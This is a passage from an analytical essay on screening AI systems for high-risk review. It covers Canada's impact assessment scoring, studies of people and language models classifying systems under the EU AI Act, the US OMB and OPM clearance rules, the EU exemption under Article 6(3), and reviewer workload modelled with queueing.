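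A points score can give more weight to serious answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire for automated decision systems in the federal government. The May 2026 version has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points in total, and 41 mitigation questions.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of all risk points |
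|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

A project that scores up to 25% of the 169 points is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and above 75% is Level IV. The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt, including the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement in decisions. Every system gets a level, so the assessment does more than an intake screen. An organisation using it as a screen would have to choose a cut-off, such as referring everything at Level III or above.

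With that cut-off, a system with very severe effects could escape review. The impact questions cover rights, health, economic interests and whether a decision is reversible. A project that got the maximum score on all 20 of them and no other points would have 52 of 169 points, or 31%, and fall in Level II, "moderate impact". No real project would score quite like that, but adding the maximum for the decision and algorithm areas would raise the total to only 44%, still in Level II. A project with the maximum for data and no impact points would score 33%, slightly more than the 31% for maximum impact alone.

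A single severe answer has even less influence. If the impact points were spread evenly, each question would be worth at most 2.6 points, or about 1.5% of the total, so changing one answer from the best to the worst would rarely change a project's level. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions. Adding scored questions makes the problem worse because it reduces the share each existing question can contribute. Under an any-yes rule, by contrast, a longer form produces more referrals.

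The mitigation questions, which cover such things as consultation, data quality, audit trails and ways to challenge a decision, can lower a project's risk score. If a project gets at least 80% of the 77 available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. A project with 95 risk points (56%) is at Level III if it has 61 mitigation points, but one more point lowers its score to 48% and moves it to Level II. The deduction rewards departments for planning safeguards early, which is sensible in an assessment that sets their obligations. In an intake screen, though, it would let a team avoid review based on safeguards that no reviewer has checked. A screen should probably score the risk without counting safeguards and leave reviewers to judge whether they work during the confirmatory review.

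The simplest way to stop a total score from hiding a severe answer is to combine the two rules. The organisation can use the score for ordinary cases but refer any system that gives one of a few severe answers, whatever its total. The Digital Transformation Agency's tool goes further, since a single medium or high rating is enough to continue the assessment. The list of severe answers has to be short, because if it grows to include confidential data, the form becomes an any-yes screen again.

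### Presumption lists

A presumption list replaces general questions about risk with a question about what the system is for. A project team should know whether its product ranks job applicants, even if it doesn't know whether the product threatens anyone's rights. One match on the list is also enough to flag the system for full review, so low-risk answers to other questions can't dilute it.

A list's sensitivity depends on what share of high-risk systems it covers and how often teams recognise their own use on it. If it covers 90% of them and teams recognise 90% of those, it finds 81 of the 100 in the running example, about as many as Screen A. Better explanations of the listed uses would improve recognition but not coverage. Lists also work poorly for general-purpose assistants, because a team may not know all the ways employees will use one. It helps to add a few questions about what the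 system can do, especially whether it can take actions without approval.

### How well people classify their own systems

All three rules depend on correct answers. A study by Schnitzer and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich shows where people have trouble answering. Their web tool turns the AI Act's risk classes into 11 questions. It recorded the clicks of the 67 employees who used it alone, and they then filled out a survey.

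Several legal terms confused the employees the researchers observed, including "AI system", "safety component", "direct interaction with natural persons" and "synthetically generated content". The Act defines a safety component differently from EU machinery law, so an engineer who knows the machinery rules could confidently give a wrong answer. Of the 21 unobserved users who reported difficulty, nine mentioned the question about whether other EU product laws apply and require an outside assessment. Answering it properly requires detailed knowledge of up to 20 laws.

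Participants used definitions and examples most. They rated the availability of an expert highest in the survey, but only 9% clicked to get the expert's contact details, so an organisation shouldn't assume people will ask for help when they need it. The study did not measure accuracy, so some of the 46 people who reported no difficulty may also have misread a question.

Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*. They asked 16 people who work on AI, seven with a legal background, to sort short descriptions of eight AI systems into the four risk classes of the Act's 2021 draft. Four were obvious cases mentioned in the draft, such as a spam filter, and four were cases that earlier publications had described as difficult. Each person first classified four systems using only the legal text, then the other four with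 the help of a 20-question decision tree.

On the obvious cases, people classified 21 of 32 correctly without the tree (65.6%) and 23 of 32 with it (71.9%). *Tough Decisions?*, a shorter report on the experiment, acknowledges that practice may have affected the results, since everyone used the tree second. Two extra correct answers are therefore very weak evidence that the tree helps.

With the tree, agreement rose from 0.32 to 0.44 on the obvious cases but fell from 0.23 to 0.09 on the difficult ones, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to Cohen's kappa. One likely reason for the drop is the tree's first question, which asks whether the system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights and EU values. Participants said they did not know when harm becomes "significant", and those who disagreed on this question went down different branches.

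The most worrying result for an intake screen is that people often underrated software that recognises patients' emotions, the only obvious case whose correct class was high-risk. Of the eight people who classified it with the tree, nearly half put it in the limited-risk class, mostly because they thought a system meant to help patients would not seriously breach anyone's rights. Several participants with a background in ethics made the opposite error and tended to call every system prohibited. One case and eight people are too few to give a reliable error rate, but these people knew more about AI than most teams that fill in intake forms and had no project of their own to defend, so those teams may underrate risk more often.

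### Language models as classifiers

An organisation could ask for a plain description of the system and have a language model choose the class. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions*, Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 classify 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices, and human reviewers confirmed an accuracy of over 85%. But overall accuracy combines misses with false alarms, which have very different consequences in a screen.

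Some tests are too small to give error rates. In *TAI Scan Tool*, Davvetas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025) combined a set of checkboxes with a language model and reported that the tool gave the correct risk level for all four test scenarios. A tool that was wrong half the time would still get all four right one time in sixteen.

The *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* is more informative because it reports results for each class. A small Mistral model classified 339 scenarios written by another language model. Outside the high-risk class, it correctly identified 89% of prohibited scenarios and 88% of limited-risk ones, but only 29% of minimal-risk ones. It therefore put about 70 of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios in too high a class.

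The effect of those errors depends on the cut-off. The published percentages imply that the model labelled about 72 scenarios prohibited, 92 high-risk, 145 limited-risk and 30 minimal-risk. If an organisation referred only the top two classes, it would review 164 of the 339 scenarios and could miss up to ten of the 86 that were high-risk. If it also referred those labelled limited-risk, it would miss at most one high-risk scenario but would review 309. Placing harmless systems one class too high does little damage under the first rule, but it makes the second almost useless because those systems are then referred for review.

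Models also differ in the direction of their errors. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) compared ten models with legal experts on a related task, scoring how well systems comply with the AI Act. A model that scores a system higher than the experts do is too lenient, which in a screen would tend to produce misses.

| Model | Same score as experts | Too lenient | Too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
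| o3 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| o3 mini | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |

The first four models all come from OpenAI, but when they were wrong, o3 was usually too strict and o3 mini was almost always too lenient. An organisation that switched from one to the other to save money would in effect change its cut-off, probably without realising it. It should rerun the same test cases whenever the model changes.

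Newer models answer questions about the AI Act well. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, tested eight assistants on 110 open-ended questions about the Act. Two simple systems built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the best specialised product each gave fully correct answers to about 89% of the questions. When a simulated user objected that the answer might contain hallucinations, one of the GPT-5.5 systems stayed at 89% and the other dropped to 85%.

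The assistants' most common failure would do little harm in a screen. The two questions with the most failures asked whether a system is high-risk if it only removes duplicate information, or only detects patterns in past decisions, for a use listed in Annex III. The answer key required a clear "no", but the assistants usually said "not necessarily", and the graders marked 88 of 96 judgements on these questions as failures. Virgolin and colleagues accept that this may partly reflect the question writer's preference. The assistants were arguably right, because such a system is still high-risk under the Act if it profiles people. A screen can also refer every "not necessarily" to a human reviewer, so this kind of error would lead to an extra review rather than a missed high-risk system.

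On this evidence, a current model given the legal text may well apply the rules better than a typical project team. But it relies on the team's description, so the quality of the questions matters even if software does all the classifying. If the description of a recruitment tool omits that it automatically rejects the lowest-scoring applicants, even a better model will classify the tool without that fact.

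### Drafting better questions

Intake forms should ask for facts and leave the judgement of risk to the organisation. *LITMUS* (2026), which proposes a way to document the risks of particular AI uses, argues that two equally informed experts can legitimately disagree about whether a risk applies, because the answer depends partly on values. They are much less likely to disagree about whether the system can send an email without approval. Facts are also easier to check later, which makes them harder to misrepresent. Several of the Australian questions could be rewritten to ask for facts.

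| Judgement the form asks for | Facts it could ask for instead |
|---|---|
| Is there meaningful human oversight? | Does a person see each output before it takes effect? Can that person change it? |
| Would harm be difficult to reverse? | What happens after a wrong output? Who can undo it, and how long does that take? |
| Is the system easy to adapt beyond its intended use? | Which databases, accounts and tools can it reach? Can it change anything in them? |
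| Does it affect vulnerable people? | Whose applications, benefits, work or treatment does the output concern? |

The organisation then needs a written rule for deciding, from these facts, which systems to refer. Keeping the rule separate from the form lets the organisation apply a new rule to old answers when the definition of high-risk changes, as it did in the US government in 2025. For this to work, the answers have to record who sees an output and what happens next. The organisation would have to ask every team again if the form had recorded only that they considered their systems low-risk.

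Factual questions make the form longer and cover only the risks that somebody thought of in advance. One open question at the end, asking what could go wrong, may bring out others. A worrying answer to it should be able to add a referral, but a reassuring one should never cancel a referral triggered by the factual answers. Schnitzer and colleagues also found that people answered with more confidence when they had a clear idea of their system's purpose and use. They recommend asking early about inputs, outputs, intended users and human oversight, even where those answers do not affect the result.

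The form should include "don't know" as an answer, and the organisation should treat it as a reason for referral. Without that option, people who are unsure may guess. The Canadian instructions tell teams to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. A team that knew nothing about its data could therefore avoid up to 55 points, more than enough to lower its result by a level. Departments must repeat the assessment before the system goes into production, which should correct many of these scores, but a one-time intake screen has no later assessment to correct them. An Australian form, the *AI Assurance Self Assessment Template Draft*, instead tells teams to treat unanswered questions as midrange risk, begin with a pilot and monitor it closely for harm.

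Treating "don't know" as a referral need not add much work. Suppose the deciding fact is unknown for 100 of the 1,000 intakes, and one in ten of these is high-risk, as in the whole group. Counting the unknown answers as "no" would clear all 100, including the ten high-risk ones. Referring them would take ten reviews for each high-risk system found, less than half of the 21 needed when moving from Screen A to Screen B. The actual effort is probably lower, because a reviewer can often settle the matter by asking the team for the missing fact.

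Before adopting a form, the organisation should test its wording. It can first watch about a dozen people fill in the form for their own projects and explain what they think each question means. Schnitzer and colleagues did this and found that people were answering a question about intended use as if it were about misuse. If the wording of a question is still in doubt, the organisation can then randomly assign each incoming project one of two versions. Detecting a difference between 30% and 50% "yes" answers takes about 90 projects per version, but a difference between 30% and 40% takes about 350, which only a large organisation would have within a year.

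To find out which wording is better, the organisation needs to test the questions on systems that independent reviewers have already classified, because a difference in "yes" answers does not show which wording is more accurate. It can write short descriptions of 20 or 30 such systems, including borderline cases, and have employees from several departments answer the questions for each one. If half of the employees overlook the same high-risk system, the question that should have caught it needs rewriting.

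## Designing the review that clears false positives

Even a well-worded intake form refers many harmless systems, which reviewers must then clear. Under Screen B, the reviewers would receive 548 systems a year, 450 of them harmless. They could mistakenly confirm a harmless system as high-risk or clear one that needed safeguards. Wrong clearances are harder to notice because nobody complains about them, whereas a project team will usually complain about a high-risk label it thinks it doesn't deserve.

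### Combined error rates

A system ends up labelled high-risk only if the screen flags it and the reviewers then confirm it. If the two stages make their errors independently, the combined sensitivity is the product of the two sensitivities, and the combined false positive rate is the product of the two false positive rates:

$$Se_{both} = Se_1 \cdot Se_2, \qquad 1 - Sp_{both} = (1 - Sp_1)(1 - Sp_2).$$

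Suppose the confirmatory review has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. Screen A flags 80 of the 100 high-risk systems, and the reviewers confirm 95% of those, or 76. It also flags 90 harmless systems, and the reviewers wrongly confirm 10% of those, or 9. With Screen B, the reviewers confirm 93 high-risk systems and wrongly confirm 45 harmless ones.

| Out of 1,000 intakes, 100 of them high-risk | Screen A | Screen B |
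|---|---|---|
| Systems sent to review | 170 | 548 |
| High-risk systems confirmed | 76 | 93 |
| High-risk systems the screen missed | 20 | 2 |
| High-risk systems the reviewers wrongly cleared | 4 | 5 |
| Harmless systems wrongly confirmed | 9 | 45 |
| Share of confirmed systems that are truly high-risk | 89% | 67% |

The review makes a high-risk label much more reliable. With Screen B, 18% of referred systems are high-risk, compared with 67% of those that reviewers confirm. However, the review can't catch high-risk systems that the screen missed, and reviewers wrongly clear a few that it referred. With Screen A, 20 of the 24 misses happen at intake, so the organisation should improve its intake form. With Screen B, five of the seven misses happen during review, so a better form would hardly help.

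Screen B's advantage also depends on how well reviewers detect high-risk systems. If their sensitivity fell to 0.80, perhaps because they had too little time, Screen B would find 78 high-risk systems, two more than Screen A finds with careful reviewers and less than a third of the referrals.

### When reviewers read the same form

The multiplication is valid only if reviewers judge the systems that were hard to screen as accurately as the ones that were easy. That is unlikely if they base their decisions on the answers the project team gave at intake.

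Suppose A and B are two cut-offs on the same questionnaire. The 18 additional high-risk systems that screen B flags are then those whose answers looked only slightly worrying. Reviewers who read only the form might confirm six of them, bringing the total confirmed to 82 instead of 93. The organisation would be doing 378 extra reviews to find six more high-risk systems, or 63 reviews for each.

The reviewers would also clear fewer false alarms. The 90 harmless systems that Screen A flags have answers that will worry a reviewer too. If the reviewers cleared only half of these systems, 45 would keep the high-risk label instead of 9. In the extreme case, a reviewer just applies a stricter cut-off to the same answers, and Screen B followed by review gives the same results as Screen A with more work.

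Like the language models discussed earlier, careful reviewers cannot compensate for facts the team left out of its description. So the second stage needs a source of information that can contradict the first stage.

### How medicine chooses a second test

Medical screening programmes usually follow a sensitive first test with one that measures something else. England's cervical screening programme first tests a sample for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers. Most infections go away without causing cancer, so a positive result is often a false alarm. Laboratory staff then examine the cells from positive samples under a microscope, a technique called cytology. Cytology detects damage rather than the virus itself, so an infection that has done no harm will usually pass this second test. The programme still invites women with HPV but normal cells for another test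 after a year instead of returning them to the ordinary schedule.

Newborn screening laboratories often run a second-tier test on the same spot of dried blood. For congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a hormone disorder, the first test uses antibodies that can also react to other steroids, which are common in the blood of premature babies. The second uses mass spectrometry to measure the steroids individually, and it removes many false alarms before anyone has to call the parents. But if a nurse writes the wrong name on the sample card, both tests will give a result for the wrong baby. Likewise, everything a reviewer infers from a project team's description of its own system depends on the team having described it correctly.

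Prostate cancer screening has good data on what a second stage gains and loses. The first test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein that rises with cancer but also with infection or harmless enlargement of the prostate. Doctors used to respond to a raised PSA with a biopsy that took samples from across the prostate. Many now do an MRI scan first and sample only the areas that look suspicious.

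*Prostate Cancer Screening with PSA and MRI Followed by Targeted Biopsy Only* (Hugosson and colleagues, 2022) reports on a Swedish trial of 17,980 men. Men with a PSA of at least 3 nanograms per millilitre had an MRI. A third of the participants were assigned to a reference group, where men with a raised PSA also had a systematic biopsy whatever the scan showed. The others had only targeted biopsies.

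| | Systematic and targeted biopsy | Targeted biopsy only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5,994 | 11,986 |
| Clinically insignificant cancer found | 72 (1.2%) | 66 (0.6%) |
| Clinically significant cancer found | 68 (1.1%) | 110 (0.9%) |

Relying on the scan halved the detection of cancers that were unlikely to cause harm. It may also have missed some significant cancers, although chance could explain the difference in detection rates (0.9% versus 1.1%). The reference group gives a more direct measure, because 10 of its 68 significant cancers turned up only in the systematic biopsies. Using the scan alone would have missed those ten, or about 15%, all of which were of intermediate risk.

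Hugosson and colleagues could count those ten only because some men had a biopsy even after a clear scan. An organisation could similarly estimate how often its reviewers wrongly clear AI systems by fully examining a random sample of referrals, whatever the ordinary review concludes.

### The US "principal basis" test

OMB's April 2025 memorandum on federal AI sets up a two-stage test, without calling it that. The first stage lists 15 categories of use that are presumed to be high-impact, ranging from the movements of industrial robots to decisions about parole. In the second, an agency can clear a listed use by finding in writing that it does not meet the definition of high-impact AI. Under that definition, the AI's output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, health, safety or access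 to employment.

The two stages overlap more than they should. OMB's list covers AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action" in one of the 15 categories. Read literally, this wording requires an agency to answer the second-stage question before it knows whether the first stage applies. An official who thinks a facial recognition tool only assists investigators could conclude that OMB never presumed it to be high-impact, and that no written finding is necessary. The list would work better as a screen if it named only the system's purpose.

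OMB requires little to clear a listed use. "An appropriate agency official" must send written documentation of the finding to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule it at any time but does not have to approve it. The official does not have to be independent of the project. OMB does require an independent reviewer for the impact assessment of a high-impact use, but a cleared use doesn't need that assessment. The independent reviewer therefore sees only systems that the agency has already accepted as high-impact.

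OMB is stricter about waivers, which excuse a high-impact use from one or more required safeguards. Only the chief AI officer can grant a waiver, and only after a risk assessment specific to the system. The officer must also report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. A clearance excuses a use from all the safeguards, yet a less senior official can issue it and nobody has to renew it. An agency that wants to avoid a burdensome requirement therefore has a reason to prefer clearance.

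OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of each clearance and waiver with its justification, as far as the law allows. This has allowed outsiders to criticise the summaries.

### What the clearance figures mean

Agencies cleared 110 presumed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, many of them at the Department of Homeland Security, according to FedScoop. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 205 active uses in the department's January 2026 inventory. The department listed 51 as high-impact, 46 as presumed high-impact but cleared, and 108 as not high-impact, before changing some labels in July.

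Homeland Security thus cleared 46 (47%) of the 97 uses that it either labelled high-impact or had presumed to be high-impact. The government-wide figure is about 20% (110 of 555). These are shares of flagged systems, so they depend partly on the base rate. They differ from the false positive rate of OMB's list, which is the share of all harmless systems that the list flags. If reviewers made no mistakes, they would clear 53% of Screen A's referrals at a base rate of 10% and 93% at a base rate of 1%, even though Screen A's false positive rate is 10% in both cases.

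A clearance share also doesn't show whether the clearances were correct, so the published counts are consistent with different error rates. Suppose the 51 high-impact labels are all right and the list missed nothing among the 108 other uses. If all 46 clearances were right, the list would have wrongly flagged 46 of 154 harmless uses, a false positive rate of 30%. If half of the clearances were wrong, the list's false positive rate would be 18%, and the review would have confirmed only 51 of 74 high-impact uses, a sensitivity of 69%.

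The reasons for individual clearances are more informative. One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that uses generative AI to help immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. Homeland Security said it cleared ELITE because the tool produces only addresses in a standard format, and no significant decision about a person is based principally on them. Varoon Mathur, a former adviser at OMB, told FedScoop that the classification was "jarring to see".

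Homeland Security's reason describes the format of the output, but the risk depends on what officers do with it. If they go to an address because the tool produced it, an error could send them to a stranger's home. If they treat the address as one lead and confirm it from another source before acting, the case for clearance is much stronger. A reviewer could find out which is true by watching officers use the tool or by comparing its addresses with the places they later visited. Without such a check, the finding is only an untested claim about how officers will behave.

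NASA told FedScoop that all of its AI uses had completed an impact assessment, and that it initially identified three as potentially high-impact before deciding that they did not meet the criteria. If those assessments were thorough, NASA has much better grounds for its clearances than an agency that checked only whether the output was a principal basis for decisions.

### Hiring software under the 2026 guidance

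The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has since explained in detail how it would apply the test to hiring. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memorandum to agency heads dated 27 August, begins with the concern that agencies may be hurting the quality and efficiency of hiring by not adopting AI. OPM wants more AI in hiring. It notes that OMB's memorandum prevails if the two conflict.

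OPM asks what the justification for a decision rests on. If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, OPM would generally not regard the AI's output as a principal basis for the decision. OPM says that human oversight alone does not exempt a system. The official's own judgement has to justify the decision, and the record has to show that it did.

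On this basis, OPM considers some uses generally not high-impact, such as drafting job announcements and checking files for missing documents. Under certain conditions, it would also allow agencies to clear AI that screens résumés against minimum qualifications, recommends which applicants to reject, or scores and ranks candidates. When AI screens résumés, the official must review the whole application package, not only the AI's summary, and must be able to reach the same result from the source documents. When AI recommends rejecting an applicant, the official must check the reasons against the application. If the official merely restates the AI's rationale, the use is high-impact.

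These conditions improve on OMB's bare phrase, and reviewers can test whether they are met. OPM tells agencies to treat a use as high-impact if officials in practice approve the AI's outputs without looking at the underlying record, regardless of the written procedure.

An agency has to make the finding before deployment, so it can only predict that busy officials will keep reading the files. If a vacancy attracts 300 applications and each takes ten minutes to read, reading them all takes 50 hours. An official who spends a minute on each AI summary instead finishes in five. Most of the time saved comes from skipping the reading that the clearance depends on, and OPM's memorandum also restates agencies' target of hiring people within 80 days.

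OPM's review requirements are loosest where the AI does the most work. When software scores candidates, an official has to be able to trace each score to the agency's rating plan and the applicant's own responses, but may review how the score was derived "in summary form". An official who receives a ranked list and an accurate-looking summary for each score will have little reason to reopen the files of people near the bottom.

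FedScoop reported in January that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had a résumé-screening tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score candidates, and that the agency had labelled it high-impact. Under OPM's guidance, the agency could now clear a tool that does the same thing if it documented enough independent review. Clearing it would correct a false positive or create a miss, depending on how officials use the scores.

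An agency could run a pilot to test whether officials' review supplies the justification for a decision. OMB exempts small, temporary pilots from the minimum safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies must still apply the safeguards where practicable. During the pilot, the agency could plant errors in 20 of the AI's summaries, such as omitting a qualification plainly stated in the application, and correct any resulting decisions before they take effect. If officials notice 19 of the errors, their review probably does supply the justification. If they notice eight, they are relying on the AI, and the agency should treat the tool as high-impact. OPM's model wording already commits an agency to revisiting its finding if testing or audits show that the review controls are not working.

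### Is the test too narrow?

Critics such as Wirtschafter and Friedler objected to OMB's "principal basis" wording before OPM issued its guidance. Friedler told FedScoop that the phrase confuses some officials and gives others a loophole if they don't want their system covered. She argues that high-impact AI usually informs a person instead of acting alone, so a test that looks for the main reason behind a decision will often miss it. She would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all.

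OMB's memorandum gives them some support. A later passage on understanding AI risk states that risks can arise even when AI "merely informs" a decision or silently declines to take an action. A tool that leaves a qualified applicant out of a search result affects that person's chances, even if the official carefully reads every file that appears.

The case for OMB's test is that Friedler's alternative would also cover many harmless tools. A program that corrects spelling in interview notes and the search function in the applicant database are both part of the hiring process. Requiring an impact assessment, monitoring and an appeals process for each would waste effort and might discourage agencies from using them.

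Both sides have a point, because their proposed rules suit different stages. Friedler's question would make a good intake screen, since it would miss few systems that affect people. "Principal basis" is closer to a question for a reviewer to investigate after referral, using evidence about how people use the output. Even then, the reviewer should not stop examining a system because it involves human judgement. Human judgement is a safeguard and, like the mitigation points in the Canadian assessment, should count only once somebody has checked that it works.

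### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act has a similar second stage in Article 6(3). The first stage is Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, and a provider can exempt a listed system if it meets at least one of four conditions. The system must be intended to:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity that someone has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
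- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, health, reliability or likely behaviour. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) points out that AI for recruitment, credit assessment, migration and law enforcement usually involves some profiling. Many of the systems whose providers would most like to use the exemption therefore don't qualify for it.

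The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives examples of what does and doesn't qualify for the exemption. Software that sorts school applications by the grade the child is applying for performs a narrow procedural task. So does software that scans visa documents, files them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. It would lose the exemption if it also labelled documents as "useful" or "less useful", because that requires a value judgement. A tool that shows an official the relevant law is preparatory, but one that recommends a decision in a specific case is not.

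The Commission gives human involvement much less weight than OPM's guidance does. It says a provider cannot escape the high-risk class simply by requiring a person to be involved. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. A US agency could clear software that ranks job applicants because officials independently check the ranking, but an EU provider could not, because ranking is more than a procedural task and evaluating applicants is profiling.

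The Commission also tries to prevent providers from splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. If several components together materially influence a decision about an individual, it treats them as one system, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that work together. The provider of a European tool similar to ELITE might claim the exemption, because turning unstructured records into structured data is one of the Act's examples of a narrow procedural task. But a reviewer would still have to check what the addresses are used for, and whether the tool predicts where a person is likely to be, which could count as profiling.

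A weakness of the four conditions is that, according to the Commission, meeting one is enough, and the provider need not separately assess whether the system could cause significant harm. Detecting duplicate benefit applications sounds like a narrow, procedural task, but software that does it could wrongly merge the files of two people with the same name, and one of them could lose a payment. The Commission also insists on reading the conditions narrowly and considering whether the system materially influences a decision. This should catch some of these cases, but a reviewer who asked about the consequences of an error would catch them more reliably.

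The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May and later extended the consultation from late June to 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding even after adoption, but market surveillance authorities will probably start from them.

### What providers must record

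European providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption. Before putting an exempted system on the market, a provider must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wants the assessment to describe the system's purpose, why it would ordinarily be high-risk, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. Authorities can ask for the assessment and reclassify the system, and they can impose penalties if they find that the provider misclassified it to avoid the rules.

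The Commission had proposed abolishing the registration duty. The law firm Cooley reports that Parliament and the Council rejected this and simplified registration instead. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect in late July. It calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but no longer requires providers to enter the list of countries where the system is available or a short summary of the grounds for the exemption.

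Removing the list of countries does little harm, but the summary of grounds was the most useful part of the entry for anyone trying to spot a bad exemption. A researcher will still see that a provider calls its tool preparatory, but not why. Authorities can obtain the full assessment, but first they need a reason to ask for it.

| | US federal clearance | EU exemption under Article 6(3) |
|---|---|---|
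| Who decides | An agency official, who notifies the chief AI officer | The provider |
| What they must show | The output is not a principal basis for a significant decision | The system performs a limited task of one of four kinds and does not profile people |
| Role of human review | Can justify clearance if the official reaches an independent judgement | Cannot justify an exemption by itself |
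| What the public can see | A summary of the decision and its justification | The system's purpose and the condition claimed, without the grounds |
| Who can reverse it | The chief AI officer | The market surveillance authority, which can also impose penalties |

Customers may provide another check. Osborne Clarke expects them to refuse to buy a system if they disagree with the provider's classification, and the Commission encourages them to look up the system in the database. But an exemption frees the customer from the duties that come with using a high-risk system, so some buyers will prefer not to question it. It is too early to know how well any of this works, because the Act's rules for Annex III systems do not apply until 2 December 2027.

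### Who should clear a system, and on what evidence

An organisation designing its own review can borrow from both regimes and avoid their shared weakness, which is that the party making the decision may want the system to pass. The person who clears a referral should be outside the project, have no stake in its launch date, and be required to sign the clearance. Only notifying a senior official makes approval the default, because the project can proceed even if the official never reads the notice.

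For uses on the presumption list, the organisation could require two reviewers to agree before clearing a system. If each has a sensitivity of 0.95 and their errors are independent, both will wrongly clear only one high-risk system in 400. But either reviewer could also wrongly object to a harmless system. If one objection were enough to confirm a system as high-risk, the number of harmless systems wrongly confirmed with Screen B would rise from 45 to about 86. The reviewers should also gather some of their evidence separately, or the second review will add little.

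The best evidence is usually something the project team did not write for the review. A system's account permissions show which databases it can change. A trial run shows what happens to an unusual application. The people who will use the output can explain what they plan to do with it, which may be very different from the process described on the form. Sales material can also help. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) warns that a provider cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its examples or marketing promote them. A reviewer would learn more from a product demonstration in which a so-called document organiser ranks job applicants than from another questionnaire.

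Not every referral needs the full review, so the reviewer should start with the answer that caused the referral and look for evidence that would show whether the concern is real. If the form flagged a meeting-notes tool because it handles employee information, the reviewer can check that the notes go only to the people who attended and that no manager will use them to assess performance. If the evidence is inconclusive, the reviewer should not clear the system, because no one is certain to look at it again before launch.

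The record should be specific enough for another person to tell when the clearance no longer holds. For example, it could say, "This tool was referred because it processes job applications, and cleared because it only removes exact duplicates. The reviewer checked it on 40 test files and confirmed that its account cannot change rankings or reject applicants. The clearance ends if it gains either permission." An entry like "Low risk, human in the loop" is too vague. The record should also name the reviewer and the system version, and keep the original intake answers.

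Some clearances should be provisional, just as a woman with HPV but normal cells is tested again later. A reviewer may be satisfied with a tool's design but unsure whether staff will rely on it more than expected. The organisation could allow the launch and set a date to check how often staff disagree with the tool. If they never do, either the tool is very accurate or they have stopped checking its output, and the reviewer should find out which before renewing the clearance.

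## Reviewer workload and its effect on missed cases

A confirmatory review involves watching people use a tool, checking its permissions and running test files. If each review takes 20 hours on average, Screen A's 170 referrals need 3,400 hours a year and Screen B's 548 need 10,960. A reviewer who can spend 1,500 hours a year on reviews will complete 75, so Screen A needs two or three reviewers and Screen B needs seven or eight.

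### Delay near full capacity

A team with enough reviewers on paper can still be slow, because referrals arrive unevenly and some reviews take much longer than others. The simplest queueing model has a single queue in which both arrivals and review lengths vary at random. If the team can complete $\mu$ reviews a year and receives $\lambda$ referrals, the average time from referral to decision, in years, is

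$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

The delay depends on the team's spare capacity. A team that can do 600 reviews has 430 to spare under Screen A but only 52 under Screen B.

| Reviews the team can complete in a year | Screen A: average days to a decision | Screen B: average days to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 600 | 0.8 | 7 |
| 560 | 0.9 | 30 |
| 550 | 1.0 | 183 |

Cutting the team's capacity from 600 reviews to 560 makes B's delay more than four times as long, and an average of 46 systems are then waiting or under review. The cut is 7% of capacity, or about half of one reviewer's annual work.

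In the model, the team works together on one case at a time, so a 20-hour review can finish in under a day. If eight reviewers each handle their own cases, with the same total capacity of 600 cases, the average case takes about 5 days under A and 10 under B. If total capacity is 560, the average under B is about 34 days. If one of the eight reviewers leaves, capacity drops from 600 to 525, and the backlog under B grows until the organisation hires someone or referrals fall.

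Reviewers can shorten the queue most easily by spending less time on each case. If the team with capacity for 560 reviews a year cut its average from 20 hours to 15, it could complete 747. In the single-queue model, B's delay would then drop from 30 days to under two. Project teams and managers would welcome the change until a badly reviewed system caused trouble.

### How much accuracy Screen B can afford to lose

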